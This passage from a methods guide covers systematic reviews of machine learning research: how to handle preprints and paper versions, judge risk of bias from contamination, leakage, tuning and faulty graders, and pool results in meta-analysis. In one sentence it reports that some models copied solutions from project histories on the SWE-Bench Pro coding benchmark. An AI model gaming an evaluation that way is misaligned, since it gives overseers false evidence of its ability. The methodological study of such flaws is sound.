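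Davidson concluded that there was no important difference, but advised caution because the median meta-analysis contained only two trials. That caution is justified because the interval includes both no difference and preprint odds ratios 29% lower than those in journals, a difference that would matter a great deal to a doctor.

In *Incorporating Preprints in Systematic Reviews*, Tong, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid having to include all preprints or none by estimating each one's chance of publication. They fitted a model to 146 COVID-19 preprints, using features such as sample size, study design, early downloads and the last author's h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone). They then compared four policies for handling preprints, using two treatments as test cases. The figures below are relative risks of death with 95% confidence intervals, and values below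 1 favour the drug.

| Policy on preprints | Hydroxychloroquine | Corticosteroids |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude all | 1.49 (1.04–2.16) | 1.10 (0.88–1.38) |
| Include all | 1.37 (0.84–2.25) | 1.01 (0.84–1.22) |
| Include those with at least a 50% chance of publication | 1.02 (0.68–1.54) | 1.03 (0.83–1.27) |
| Weight each by its chance of publication | 1.02 (0.67–1.54) | 1.05 (0.85–1.30) |

Later evidence indicated that hydroxychloroquine makes little difference to deaths and that corticosteroids probably reduce them in severe cases. For hydroxychloroquine, weighting the preprints gave an estimate close to the later finding, while the published papers alone suggested that the drug was harmful. For corticosteroids, the preprints alone suggested a benefit (0.76), so giving them less influence moved the estimate slightly away from the later finding. The intervals overlap so much that neither case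 is strong evidence for or against weighting.

A bigger problem is that the chance of publication is a poor substitute for quality. Journals had published only 23 of the 146 preprints when Tong and colleagues stopped counting in September 2020, so the published examples used to train the model were mostly ones that had been published quickly. The model gave the only randomised trial among the corticosteroid preprints a score of 0.000. It also uses the last author's citation record, which is no evidence that a result is true.

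A single bad preprint can do more damage than these averages suggest. In July 2021, the preprint server Research Square withdrew a preprint reporting a large trial of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, over evidence of plagiarism and anomalies in its data. Several meta-analyses had already included the trial. Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021) reported that the team behind one of them planned to retract its paper and submit a revised version.

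Cruciani, Pati and colleagues (2021), in *Correction*, describe a more avoidable mistake. They submitted their meta-analysis in August, unaware of the withdrawal weeks earlier. When they repeated the analysis without the trial, ivermectin no longer appeared to reduce deaths among severely ill patients. Their overall conclusion hardly changed, because they had already rated the evidence as low quality.

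Excluding preprints would have kept out this trial, but journal articles can also be retracted. Izcovich, Ragusa and colleagues (2022) explain in *Correction* that their review of COVID-19 risk factors included an article that was retracted after they found it but before they submitted the review. A check on the day of submission would have caught both errors.

### How well conferences filter papers

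Excluding preprints makes sense only if peer review separates sound papers from unsound ones. The organisers of NeurIPS have twice tested their process by sending a random tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the larger test, from 2021, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. In that test, neither committee knew that another was judging the same papers.

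Of 882 papers, both committees accepted 99 and exactly one committee accepted 203, so they disagreed on 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate (22.7%) would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35%. Among accepted papers, the other committee rejected 50.6%, compared with 77% under random choice. Each committee rejected about a third of the 302 papers that at least one committee accepted.

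If a borderline rejection and a borderline acceptance count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls to 16%. But the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, which all count as agreement. Excluding them raises the original rate to 27%.

A review team can't solve this by reading only the papers that a conference selects for talks. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks, and only three were on both lists.

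The earlier test, in 2014, gave similar results on 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, also modelled that year's review scores. After they corrected for harsh and generous reviewers, about half of the remaining variation reflected opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. They then compared the scores with citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, there was almost no correlation (0.05), but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at picking out good ones. Citations measure influence, not accuracy, so this is only indirect evidence about whether the results were right.

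This gives some support to excluding preprints, since a systematic review needs to filter out the worst papers more than to rank the best. But authors usually resubmit rejected papers. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. If that chance held for three independent attempts, 1 − 0.851³, or 38%, of rejected papers would be accepted. The real figure could be lower, because papers that keep failing are worse on average, or higher, because authors revise their work and try easier venues. Peer review may therefore delay weak papers more often than it prevents their publication.

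Conference reviewers also judge novelty, so they may reject a careful replication that finds no improvement, even though a systematic review needs it. Both experiments also took place before ChatGPT was released, so they can't show how well committees handle papers or reviews written by a language model.

For most machine learning reviews, the best policy is to admit preprints and appraise them for bias in the same way as published papers. The team then repeats its synthesis with only the peer-reviewed papers and reports both results if they differ. Excluding preprints may still suit a team that lacks the time or expertise to appraise papers itself, but the team should warn readers that its results are probably biased towards positive findings.

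### One study under several titles

When a team admits preprints, the same study can appear more than once. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, looked for the published versions of 141,961 computer science preprints first posted on arXiv between 2008 and 2017. They found 65.7% under the same title and another 11.4% under a changed one. Each of the remaining 23% was either unpublished or missed by the search.

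These figures come from an earlier period, when information theory, not machine learning, was the largest category. The share of preprints that reached publication was already falling, although the newest papers had had only about two years to be published. The 40% in Rezaee's review is weak evidence that more papers now stay on arXiv, because the sample is small and selective and some of those papers may still be published.

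The way Lin and colleagues found the published versions is more useful to a reviewer than the totals. arXiv's own records named a venue or gave a publisher's identifier for only 28.7% of the preprints. Searching two databases, Crossref and DBLP, for the same title and first author found another 37.0%. For the rest, they trained a language model to recognise when two different titles belonged to the same paper. It matched another 11.4%, but that figure is approximate because the model was right 78% of the time in a test. By these figures, arXiv's records lead to 37% of the published versions (28.7/77.1) and a title search raises this to 85%, so a team that stops there misses about one in seven.

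One paper in their training data had a different title in each of its four versions. It began as "Fully Convolutional Network-based Multi-Task Learning for Rectum and Rectal Cancer Segmentation" and ended as "Reducing the Model Variance of Rectal Cancer Segmentation Network". arXiv keeps all four versions under one identifier, so a search of arXiv alone returns one record. But if a reference list gives the first title and another database gives the last, software that removes duplicates by comparing titles could easily keep both.

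Double counting makes a review's result look more certain than it is. In the zinc example, the combined estimate was 1.2 days with a standard error of 0.45. If the team counted the larger trial twice, the estimate would barely change, to 1.1 days, but the standard error would drop to 0.33 even though no patients had been added.

### Why similar text can hide different results

A team might hope that all the versions are close enough for the choice not to matter. Klein, Farb and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions*, compared thousands of arXiv papers with their final published texts and found very little difference. Their main measure of meaning was cosine similarity. It turns each text into a list of word counts, *a* and *b*, and calculates

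Σ*a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub>* / (√Σ*a<sub>i</sub>*² × √Σ*b<sub>i</sub>*²)

The score is 1 if every word appears in the same proportion in both texts. About 80% of the papers' main texts scored above 0.9. The scores were fairly similar when Klein and colleagues used the first arXiv version instead of the last.

More than half of these papers came from one journal, *Physics Letters B*, so they provide little evidence about machine learning. A more basic problem is that ordinary words far outnumber numerical results, so changing the results barely lowers the similarity. If a text has 100 different words that each appear ten times and 50 numerical results that each appear once, changing all 50 results still leaves a similarity of 10,000/10,050, or 0.995.

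The measure also ignores word order, so "Falcon beats Heron" and "Heron beats Falcon" count as identical. Klein and colleagues removed common words before counting, and standard lists of such words include "not". They also left out images, so a redrawn graph would not affect the score. These measures are reasonable for their question, which was whether publishers earn their fees by improving the text. But a reviewer has to compare the actual numbers in each version, as Bai and colleagues did.

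### Keeping track of versions

The team should give each study one entry in its records and attach every report of the study to it. An arXiv paper is best labelled by its identifier without the version suffix (such as v1 or v2), because that identifier stays the same when the title changes. Whoever extracts the data should record the version number and date and save a copy of the file. The copy matters most for company reports and blog posts, which can change without leaving an earlier version online.

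To find other reports of a study, the team checks the arXiv record, then searches for the title, and then for the first author together with the name of the method or dataset. Shared authors, a shared code repository and identical rows in a results table are good evidence that two reports with different titles describe the same study. The living review that supplied Davidson and colleagues' trials used software that sent an alert whenever a preprint changed or appeared in a journal, and pairs of researchers then extracted any new data.

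The protocol should specify which version of a paper to use. Otherwise, the team could choose the version whose results it prefers. A sensible default is the latest version available on a fixed date, whether on arXiv or in conference proceedings. Always preferring the peer-reviewed version is less reliable, because authors sometimes correct errors on arXiv after the conference.

The latest version isn't always right, either. Two trials in Bai and colleagues' study reversed their conclusions. One had first reported a benefit because of errors in its analysis, and the corrected article reported none. The other went from no benefit to a benefit after its researchers changed their statistical method, and that kind of reversal should make a reviewer more suspicious.

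The team should also read a preprint's first version and record any changes to the main results. If a later version omits a benchmark on which the method did badly, the team should keep the old result and note possible selective reporting. If the authors have replaced the model they tested with a newer one, the two versions contain different experiments, and both may be eligible. They still belong to one study, so the team shouldn't treat them as independent evidence.

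The team needs to check every paper for a newer version again just before submitting its review, and once more before publication. Researchers often skip this. *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19* examined preprints cited by four leading medical journals in 2020. Of the 124 that also appeared in a journal, 51 had already been published there when the citing article came online, 33 of them at least two months earlier. In 21 of these 51, the data or conclusions differed between the cited preprint and the published article.

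Withdrawals need their own rule. When authors withdraw an arXiv paper, arXiv adds a new version with a notice and leaves the earlier ones online, so someone who opens an old link to the first PDF may never see it. The right response depends on the reason:

- If the data are fabricated or an error invalidates the results, the team removes the study from the synthesis and lists it among the exclusions.
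- If the authors have merged the paper into another one, the newer paper takes its place.
- If the reason has nothing to do with the results, such as a dispute over authorship, the team can keep the study and show the synthesis with and without it.

If authors withdraw a preprint after the review is published, the team repeats the analysis and publishes a correction. Withdrawals are too rare to serve as a quality check. Authors withdrew only two of the 152 preprints in Bai and colleagues' study, although 31 had a high risk of bias.

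### What this costs for 200 papers

Suppose a review includes 200 papers, all on arXiv, and the proportions that Lin and colleagues found still hold. About 154 papers then have a published version. Of the other 46, about 27%, or 12, have more than one version on arXiv. In total, about 166 papers have at least two texts to compare. If the main result differs in 28% of them, as in Bai and colleagues' trials, the team has about 46 differences to resolve. The minutes per task below are guesses.

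| Task | Papers | Minutes per paper | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the version and save the file | 200 | 2 | 6.7 |
| Search for other reports | 200 | 6 | 20.0 |
| Compare the main results | 166 | 15 | 41.5 |
| Resolve differences | 46 | 30 | 23.0 |
| Two later checks for updates and withdrawals | 200 | 6 | 20.0 |
| **Total** | | | **111.2** |

This is about three weeks of full-time work for one person. A second person who repeated the comparisons and helped resolve the differences would add about 65 hours. The total depends much more on the guesses about time than on the share of published papers. It would fall to about 102 hours if 40% of the papers existed only on arXiv, but doubling all the time guesses would double it to 222 hours.

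A script can look up new arXiv versions of all 200 papers in minutes, which would shorten the later checks. A team with less time could compare versions only for the papers whose numbers it uses in its main synthesis. With 40 such papers, the comparisons would take 10 hours instead of 41.5.

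## Judging whether a machine learning result is biased

Once the team has decided which version of each paper to use, it has to judge how far to trust the results. A typical machine learning paper reports that a new method beats an older one. The new method may be better, or it may have scored higher because its training data included the test questions or because the researchers put far more effort into it than into the older one. Medical risk-of-bias tools give reviewers a consistent way to look for alternative explanations like these, but they leave out several that matter a great deal in machine learning.

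### How the medical tools work

Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, describe RoB 2, the tool that Cochrane, a large network of medical reviewers, recommends for randomised trials. Reviewers use it to judge a single result, not a whole paper, because one trial may measure deaths well and pain badly. It has five domains, each a route by which bias can enter:

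- the randomisation process
- deviations from the intended treatment
- missing outcome data
- measurement of the outcome
- selection of the reported result

In each domain, the reviewer answers signalling questions, such as whether the people assessing the outcome knew which treatment each patient had received. The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information". An algorithm uses the answers to propose a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, and the reviewer can override the rating by giving a reason.

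The overall rating is at least as bad as the worst domain. In the zinc example, a taste that reveals the treatment could put the trial at high risk in the measurement domain, and careful randomisation would not make up for it. A summed score would hide this, since the trial might still score four out of five. An earlier edition of Cochrane's handbook "emphatically discouraged" such scores. *A critique of narrative reviews of the evidence-base for ECT in depression* describes a review that used one. Its scale gave an item about patients' own ratings as much weight as one about randomisation, and treated "unclear" as "no".

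A different tool, PROBAST, covers prediction models, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack over ten years. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates it to cover machine learning. It has 34 signalling questions in four domains: participants and data sources, predictors (the model's inputs), outcome, and analysis. Sixteen questions concern how well researchers built the model, and 18 how well they tested it. A model's score can be trustworthy or misleading whether the model is good or poor. Reviewers rate each domain low, high or unclear, and a single "no" doesn't automatically make the rating high.

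Three of RoB 2's domains transfer to machine learning with little change. Selection of the reported result is a risk in any field, because authors can choose which results to report. Outcome data are missing when a model times out or refuses to answer and the authors leave those questions out of the model's score. To judge measurement of the outcome, reviewers assess the grader, which is often a program. PROBAST+AI's analysis domain also transfers well, and one of its questions is specifically about leakage between training and test data.

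RoB 2's domain on randomisation mostly doesn't apply to machine learning. A trial needs randomisation because each patient usually gets one treatment, so the groups could differ from the start, but two models can answer the same questions. The domain on deviations from the intended treatment was written for patients and doctors, who may behave differently if they know the treatment. However, its question about whether both groups received the same additional care is close to asking whether both models received the same tuning and computing power. Higgins and colleagues instruct reviewers not to add domains to RoB 2, so a team reviewing machine learning research needs a separate tool.

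### Contamination and leakage

Data contamination is an overlap between the test set and a model's training data, which lets the model reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four common routes. Developers may collect the benchmark's own files from the web, collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions, or fine-tune the model on examples that resemble the test. Some developers include test questions on purpose.

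OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives clear evidence of contamination in a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. Versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task for at least some bugs. This proves that the models had been exposed to those bugs, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained as a result.

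Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, estimated the effect of contamination for 47 public models on four benchmarks. They compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases, reasoning that a model that had memorised the wording would do worse on the paraphrases. The models ranked almost identically on the two versions, with a correlation of 0.997, and none moved more than three places. The method did detect a large effect in Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. After a correction for the difficulty of the paraphrases, those models scored an average of 18.7 percentage points higher on the original wording.

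That correction limits what the study can detect. Some paraphrases were harder for every model, so Xiao and Cheng subtracted the gap they found in an ordinary Llama 2 model, which they assumed was uncontaminated. The subtraction would hide any contamination that the other models shared with it. The 47 models are also from the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and newer ones may differ more in their training data. Still, reviewers can take from the study that contamination casts more doubt on a claim that a model solves 90% of the problems than on a claim that it beats another model, unless one of the two was much more contaminated. The largest gap in the sample, 16.4 points for one Qwen model on a set of maths problems, shows that this can happen.

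Authors can also check for contamination themselves. *IronLLM* (2026) searched its training data for overlaps, removed the affected test questions and scored the model again. On most benchmarks, the score changed by no more than 2.5 points. A reviewer could reasonably give the paper credit for this check and still ask how much the scores changed on the other benchmarks.

Leakage is broader than contamination. It occurs whenever information from the test data influences how researchers build or choose a model. For instance, a team might use data from all its patients to decide which blood tests predict a disease, and only then set some patients aside as a test group. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage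 and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

Those counts don't measure how much leakage affects results. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compares leaky and clean procedures on 2,047 datasets. It measures performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Choosing among model configurations by their test scores added 0.040 to AUC, while using the test data to decide when to stop training added only 0.008. A reviewer should therefore ask what kind of leakage a paper has, not just whether it has any.

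Comparing published studies gives a less reliable estimate of leakage's effect. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), a systematic review, found that reported accuracy rose with the severity of leakage, starting from a mean of 80% in the five studies with little leakage. But the studies also differed in their patients and models, which could explain part of the rise. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) uses a better design for this question, pairing each leaky run with a clean one that has the same data, split, type of model and metric.

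### Unequal comparisons and lucky choices

Researchers usually know their own method better than the ones they compare it with. They may try hundreds of settings for their own method but run the older method, the baseline, with its default settings. The new method can then score higher even if the two would tie with equal tuning. The 0.040 gain from choosing configurations by test score gives a rough idea of the advantage from tuning only one method, although that figure also includes the benefit of using test scores to choose.

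An inadequate baseline can also lead researchers to credit the wrong part of a system. Rezaee describes an experiment in which Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three widely cited systems for forecasting time series. The simpler versions matched or beat the originals and used up to 1,000 times less computing time. The original results may have been accurate, but they were poor evidence that a language model helps with forecasting.

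Computing power can distort a comparison by giving one system more attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time. With five independent attempts, it solves the problem at least once with probability 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83%. If a paper compares that 83% with a rival's success rate on a single attempt, the difference mostly reflects the number of attempts.

Researchers can also select among results that differ only by chance. Training usually depends on a random seed, a number that sets, for example, the model's starting values. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, picking the seed with the best test score added 0.045 AUC, slightly more than picking the best configuration did, and raised the score on 92% of the datasets. If the scores from different seeds follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. An author who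 reports only that run is reporting a real result, but a reader who repeats the experiment should expect a lower score.

Prompts can make an even bigger difference. Rezaee cites an experiment by Fatemi and colleagues that kept the model, task and graph (a network of linked points) the same and varied only how the prompt described the graph. Accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. A comparison that uses a single prompt may therefore be weak evidence of which model is better in general.

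Authors can select benchmarks too. Two equally good methods tested on 20 benchmarks might differ by chance on each one, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the authors report only the five benchmarks most favourable to their method, it will appear to lead by about 2.4 points on average. Reviewers can rarely detect this directly, because few machine learning teams publish a plan before running their experiments. A paper gives reason for suspicion if it omits a standard benchmark without explanation or drops a benchmark between versions.

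Some benchmarks favour one kind of method even when authors report every result. Rezaee notes that popular collections of data tables contain mostly small and medium-sized tables, on which a newer type of general-purpose model already does well. Good results on these collections don't justify a claim about large tables.

### Faulty graders

A program usually grades the answers in a large benchmark, and it can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of tests decides whether a model has fixed each bug. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks and applied them to fixes by the 30 leading systems. About one in five fixes that had passed now failed. The top system's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

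OpenAI found the opposite fault in the same benchmark. It audited 138 tasks that one of its models had often failed, and at least 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Many of the tests rejected correct fixes, for example because they required a function name that wasn't in the task description.

Yu and colleagues examined fixes that had passed, so they could only find tests that were too lenient. OpenAI chose tasks that a model had failed, which are more likely to have overly strict tests. Neither study shows whether the average score is too high or too low. But if the stronger tests are right, faulty graders can reorder a leaderboard much more than contamination did in Xiao and Cheng's findings.

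OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. If that estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so the best score, 80.3%, must include passes on broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Lenient tests are one likely reason. They were the most common fault in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

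A reviewer who rated the grading of SWE-Bench Pro as sound in March would have had to change that rating in July. The team should date its ratings and look for new audits when it makes its final check for newer versions.

### SRB-6, an instrument for machine learning

Rezaee (August 2026) devised a six-domain instrument, SRB-6, and applied it to the 43 studies that mattered most for the review's conclusions.

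| Domain | A study is at high risk if… | Low | High | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline adequacy | it compares the system only with people, with other language-based systems or with nothing | 49% | 14% | 37% |
| Information parity | one side has text or training data that the other can't use | 28% | 9% | 63% |
| Budget parity | equal accuracy hides a roughly tenfold difference in cost | 9% | 5% | 86% |
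| Contamination control | a later audit found contamination that the study had missed | 9% | 2% | 88% |
| Construct validity | it makes a claim about how a model works from accuracy alone | 35% | 9% | 56% |
| Evaluative independence | only the system's own authors have evaluated it | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Of the 258 ratings, 32% were low risk, 13% were high risk and 55% were unclear. An unclear rating reflects gaps in reporting and doesn't mean the study was done badly. For example, a study that never mentions contamination may have none. Rezaee bases the ratings on the sources read for the review, so some of the missing information may be available elsewhere, perhaps in a study's code.

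Half of the high ratings came from evaluative independence, the only domain where the answer was always available. Without that domain, 66% of the ratings are unclear and 8% are high. The small number of high ratings is therefore not evidence that the studies are unbiased. These rules make it almost impossible to rate a study high for contamination, because someone else must have audited it first.

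Rezaee made all the ratings alone, so nobody knows whether a second person would agree. This is a concern because *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* reports only modest agreement between users of RoB 2's predecessor, which is much better established than Rezaee's tool. Rezaee also chose some of the domains after seeing which problems mattered in the evidence. It is safer to set the domains in the protocol, after testing them on a few papers that won't be in the review.

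SRB-6 also has no domains for the choice of seeds and prompts, missing answers, selective reporting or faulty graders. But its questions about information and budgets are good, and a team could keep them while adding domains for the rest.

It is debatable whether developers evaluating their own systems should count as a separate domain. Their interest in a good result biases the evaluation through the other faults, such as weak baselines and discarded runs, so rating it separately may count the same problem twice. However, a reviewer can't see discarded runs, and the authors' affiliation is some evidence about them. Critics of the earlier Cochrane tool similarly complained that it omitted funding and conflicts of interest. A reasonable compromise is to record who did the evaluation next to the ratings, and check whether independent studies find smaller effects.

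Better reporting would resolve many unclear ratings. Princeton University's *REFORMS* (2024) provides reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, though it isn't a risk-of-bias tool. Reporting is also incomplete in medical journals. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023) examined 152 studies of clinical prediction models that used machine learning in *Systematic review identifies the design and methodological conduct of studies*, and found that 82% reported no sample size calculation.

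### Rating an invented paper

Suppose a company reports that its bug-fixing agent, Kestrel, solves 60% of the tasks in a public benchmark, while an older agent, Wren, solves 50%. Both use the same language model. The review team wants to appraise one result, Kestrel's lead of 10 percentage points.

| Domain | What the team finds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The tasks are older than the language model, but both agents use that model | Low |
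| Choice of prompts | The company tried 12 prompts for Kestrel on the test tasks and kept the best | High |
| Baseline tuning | Wren ran with its default prompt | High |
| Compute | The paper gives no costs or numbers of attempts | Unclear |
| Missing data | Kestrel timed out on 30 of the 400 tasks, and the paper leaves them out of its score | High |
| Grading | The same tests graded both agents, but the paper reports no check of the fixes that passed | Unclear |
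| Selective reporting | The first preprint had a second benchmark, on which Wren won | High |

The contamination rating applies only to Kestrel's lead over the other agent. The rating would be "unclear" for the claim that Kestrel solves 60% of the tasks, because memorised fixes could raise both agents' scores.

The team can correct for some of these faults. Kestrel solved 222 of the 370 tasks it finished. If timeouts count as failures, its score is 222/400, or 55.5%, and its lead shrinks to 5.5 points. If the 12 prompts are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the 12 would on average score 1.63 × 2, or 3.3 points, above the mean. Subtracting that leaves a lead of about 2 points. This second correction depends on a guess, so it belongs in a sensitivity analysis and not in the main result.

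Overall, the lead is at high risk of bias. Under a worst-domain rule, many machine learning results may get the same overall rating, which would make that rating useless for telling them apart. The team should publish the rating for each domain and repeat its synthesis without the results at high risk in the domains that matter most. Medical reviewers often skip this last step. In a sample of 100 Cochrane reviews from 2014, 70% planned sensitivity analyses based on risk of bias, but only a minority did them.

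### Rerunning the code

Unlike medical reviewers, machine learning reviewers can sometimes repeat the whole experiment. With the code and data, they could run Kestrel with several prompts, give Wren the same amount of tuning and count the attempts. This would settle some ratings that the text leaves unclear.

But running the authors' code unchanged is a weak test of bias. If the code lets test data into training, a rerun will produce the same inflated score. A reviewer has to read the code or change the experiment, as Tan and colleagues did when they removed the language models. Rerunning the code also won't reveal benchmarks that the authors tried but didn't report.

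Reviewers can send questions to a closed model through the developer's interface, but they can't search its training data or retrain it without the test questions. OpenAI had to look for contamination indirectly, by having one model prompt others for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. A task may have been in a model's training data even if such a probe finds nothing.

Rerunning every experiment would cost too much. Suppose one attempt at a bug-fixing task costs $1. Running two agents five times each on 500 tasks would cost $5,000, and doing this for 40 papers would cost $200,000. Checking the grader also takes skilled labour. In OpenAI's first audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, or at least 828 reviews in total. At a guess of one hour each, those reviews would take one person about 20 weeks of full-time work, and they covered just over a quarter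 of one benchmark.

Checking a result takes much less computing when developers release their model's answers. Xiao and Cheng did their whole analysis on a laptop, without running any models, by using a public record of which questions each model had answered correctly. If Kestrel's developers had released such a record, the team could have recalculated the score with timeouts counted as failures and looked at the tasks where only Kestrel succeeded.

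A sensible plan for most reviews is to appraise every paper from its text, then look for released answers and code where a rating is unclear. The team can limit reruns to the few results that could change the review's conclusion, and the protocol should define which results those are.

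## Combining results across papers

After appraising the results, the team decides whether to average them. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, opens with a section called "Do not start here!" because an average of biased or mismatched studies can be badly misleading. Meta-analysis is harder in machine learning because papers often omit the numbers it needs, and many test the same few models on the same benchmarks.

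### How the averaging works

The team first expresses each result as an effect size, a measure of the same comparison, calculated the same way for every study. This might be a ratio of death rates for a drug, or the percentage-point gain in accuracy over a baseline for a machine learning method.

As in the zinc example, the team then weights each result by 1/*v*, where *v* is the variance (the square of the standard error). The simplest version of this method, the fixed-effect model, usually assumes that every study estimates the same true effect and that the results differ only by chance.

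That assumption is rarely plausible for machine learning. Suppose three papers test an invented prompting method called Lantern, each on a different model.

| Paper | Gain in points | Standard error | Share of weight, fixed-effect | Share of weight, random-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 67% | 37% |
| B | 6 | 2 | 17% | 31% |
| C | 10 | 2 | 17% | 31% |
| **Average gain (standard error)** | | | **4.0 (0.8)** | **5.8 (2.5)** |

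To check whether chance could explain the differences, the team calculates *Q* = Σ*w<sub>i</sub>*(*y<sub>i</sub>* − *ȳ*)², where *w<sub>i</sub>* is a paper's weight, *y<sub>i</sub>* its gain and *ȳ* the fixed-effect average. Here *Q* is 1 × 2² + 0.25 × 2² + 0.25 × 6², or 14. If chance alone caused the differences, *Q* would average 2, one less than the number of papers. The excess as a share of *Q*, called I², is 12/14, or 86%, so most of the variation probably reflects heterogeneity, the reviewers' term for real differences between studies.

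I² is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how large the differences between papers are. If every gain and standard error in the table were a tenth as big, I² would still be 86%, even though the gains would differ by less than a point.

A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary from study to study, with a variance called τ² (tau squared). Each study's weight becomes 1/(*v* + τ²). The simplest method of estimating τ² gives 16 here, which means Lantern's true gain varies between settings with a standard deviation of 4 points. Paper A now gets a weight of 1/17 and the others 1/20 each, so the weights are nearly equal.

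A random-effects model suits the data better, but it gives imprecise studies more influence. If small studies report inflated effects, perhaps because of publication bias, the random-effects average will be inflated too.

Someone deciding whether to use Lantern also needs a prediction interval, the range likely to contain the true gain in a new setting. If τ² is exactly 16, the 95% interval runs from about −3.5 to 15 points, so Lantern could still do harm in a new setting even though it helped in all three papers. The real uncertainty is larger, because three papers give only a rough estimate of τ².

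### What machine learning papers leave out

A result needs a standard error before it can be weighted in a meta-analysis. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results (cited in Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026, *EvalSafetyGap*).

A review team can sometimes calculate part of the error that a paper doesn't report. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Suppose a new method scores 60% and an old one 55% on 400 questions. If the two scores were independent, the 5-point difference would have a standard error of 3.5 points.

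But both methods answered the same questions. If the new method got 30 questions right that the old one missed, and missed 10 that the old one got right, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the result deserves about five times as much weight. The team can't calculate those counts from the two published scores. It needs each method's answers, or at least a record of which ones were right.

Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) studied pruning, which removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller. In one setting, close to the point where accuracy collapses, changing only the random seed moved accuracy from 88% to 61%, a difference that readers can't see when a paper reports only one run.

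Baseline scores are sometimes missing too. *AuditKIT* (2026) tested pruned models on 100 questions, with one run each, but did not keep the unpruned model's scores. It reports that the most lightly pruned model retained 41% of the baseline's accuracy. That could mean a fall from 90% to 37% or from 50% to 21%, so a reviewer can't convert the result into a drop in percentage points.

Even a complete set of numbers may not measure what its label suggests. An earlier draft of *Task-Aware Spectral Pruning* (2026) attributed a score of 79.2 to MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. The 2026 paper corrects this, as the score came from the older, easier MMLU. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) used whichever of two accuracy measures was higher for each task, so it may have compared methods using different measures on the same task. Its appendix recalculates all the results with one fixed measure per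 task.

When studies use different scales, medical and social scientists often divide each difference by a standard deviation. Hedges' *g*, a common version, includes a small correction for small samples. In studies of people, the standard deviation usually measures the spread among participants, but a test of a model has no participants. If the researcher uses the standard deviation across random seeds, and it is 1 point, a gain of 2 points is 2 standard deviations. If the researcher uses the standard deviation across questions marked right or wrong, which is about 50 points, the same gain is 0.04 standard deviations, so pooling the two results would be meaningless.

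### Why twenty papers can be worth two

The formulas so far assume that the errors in different studies are independent. Zinc trials recruit different patients, so an unlucky sample in one has no effect on the next. But if 20 papers test a method with the same model and benchmark, and the questions happen to suit that method, all 20 will overstate its value.

Suppose *k* papers are equally precise, each with variance *v*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is (*v*/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The number of independent papers that would give the same variance is therefore

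*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Twenty papers with a pairwise correlation of *r* = 0.5 provide as much information as about 1.9 independent papers, from 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5). Adding 180 more papers of the same kind raises this only to 1.99, and it can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2. A single paper with a different model and different questions would add far more than those 180.

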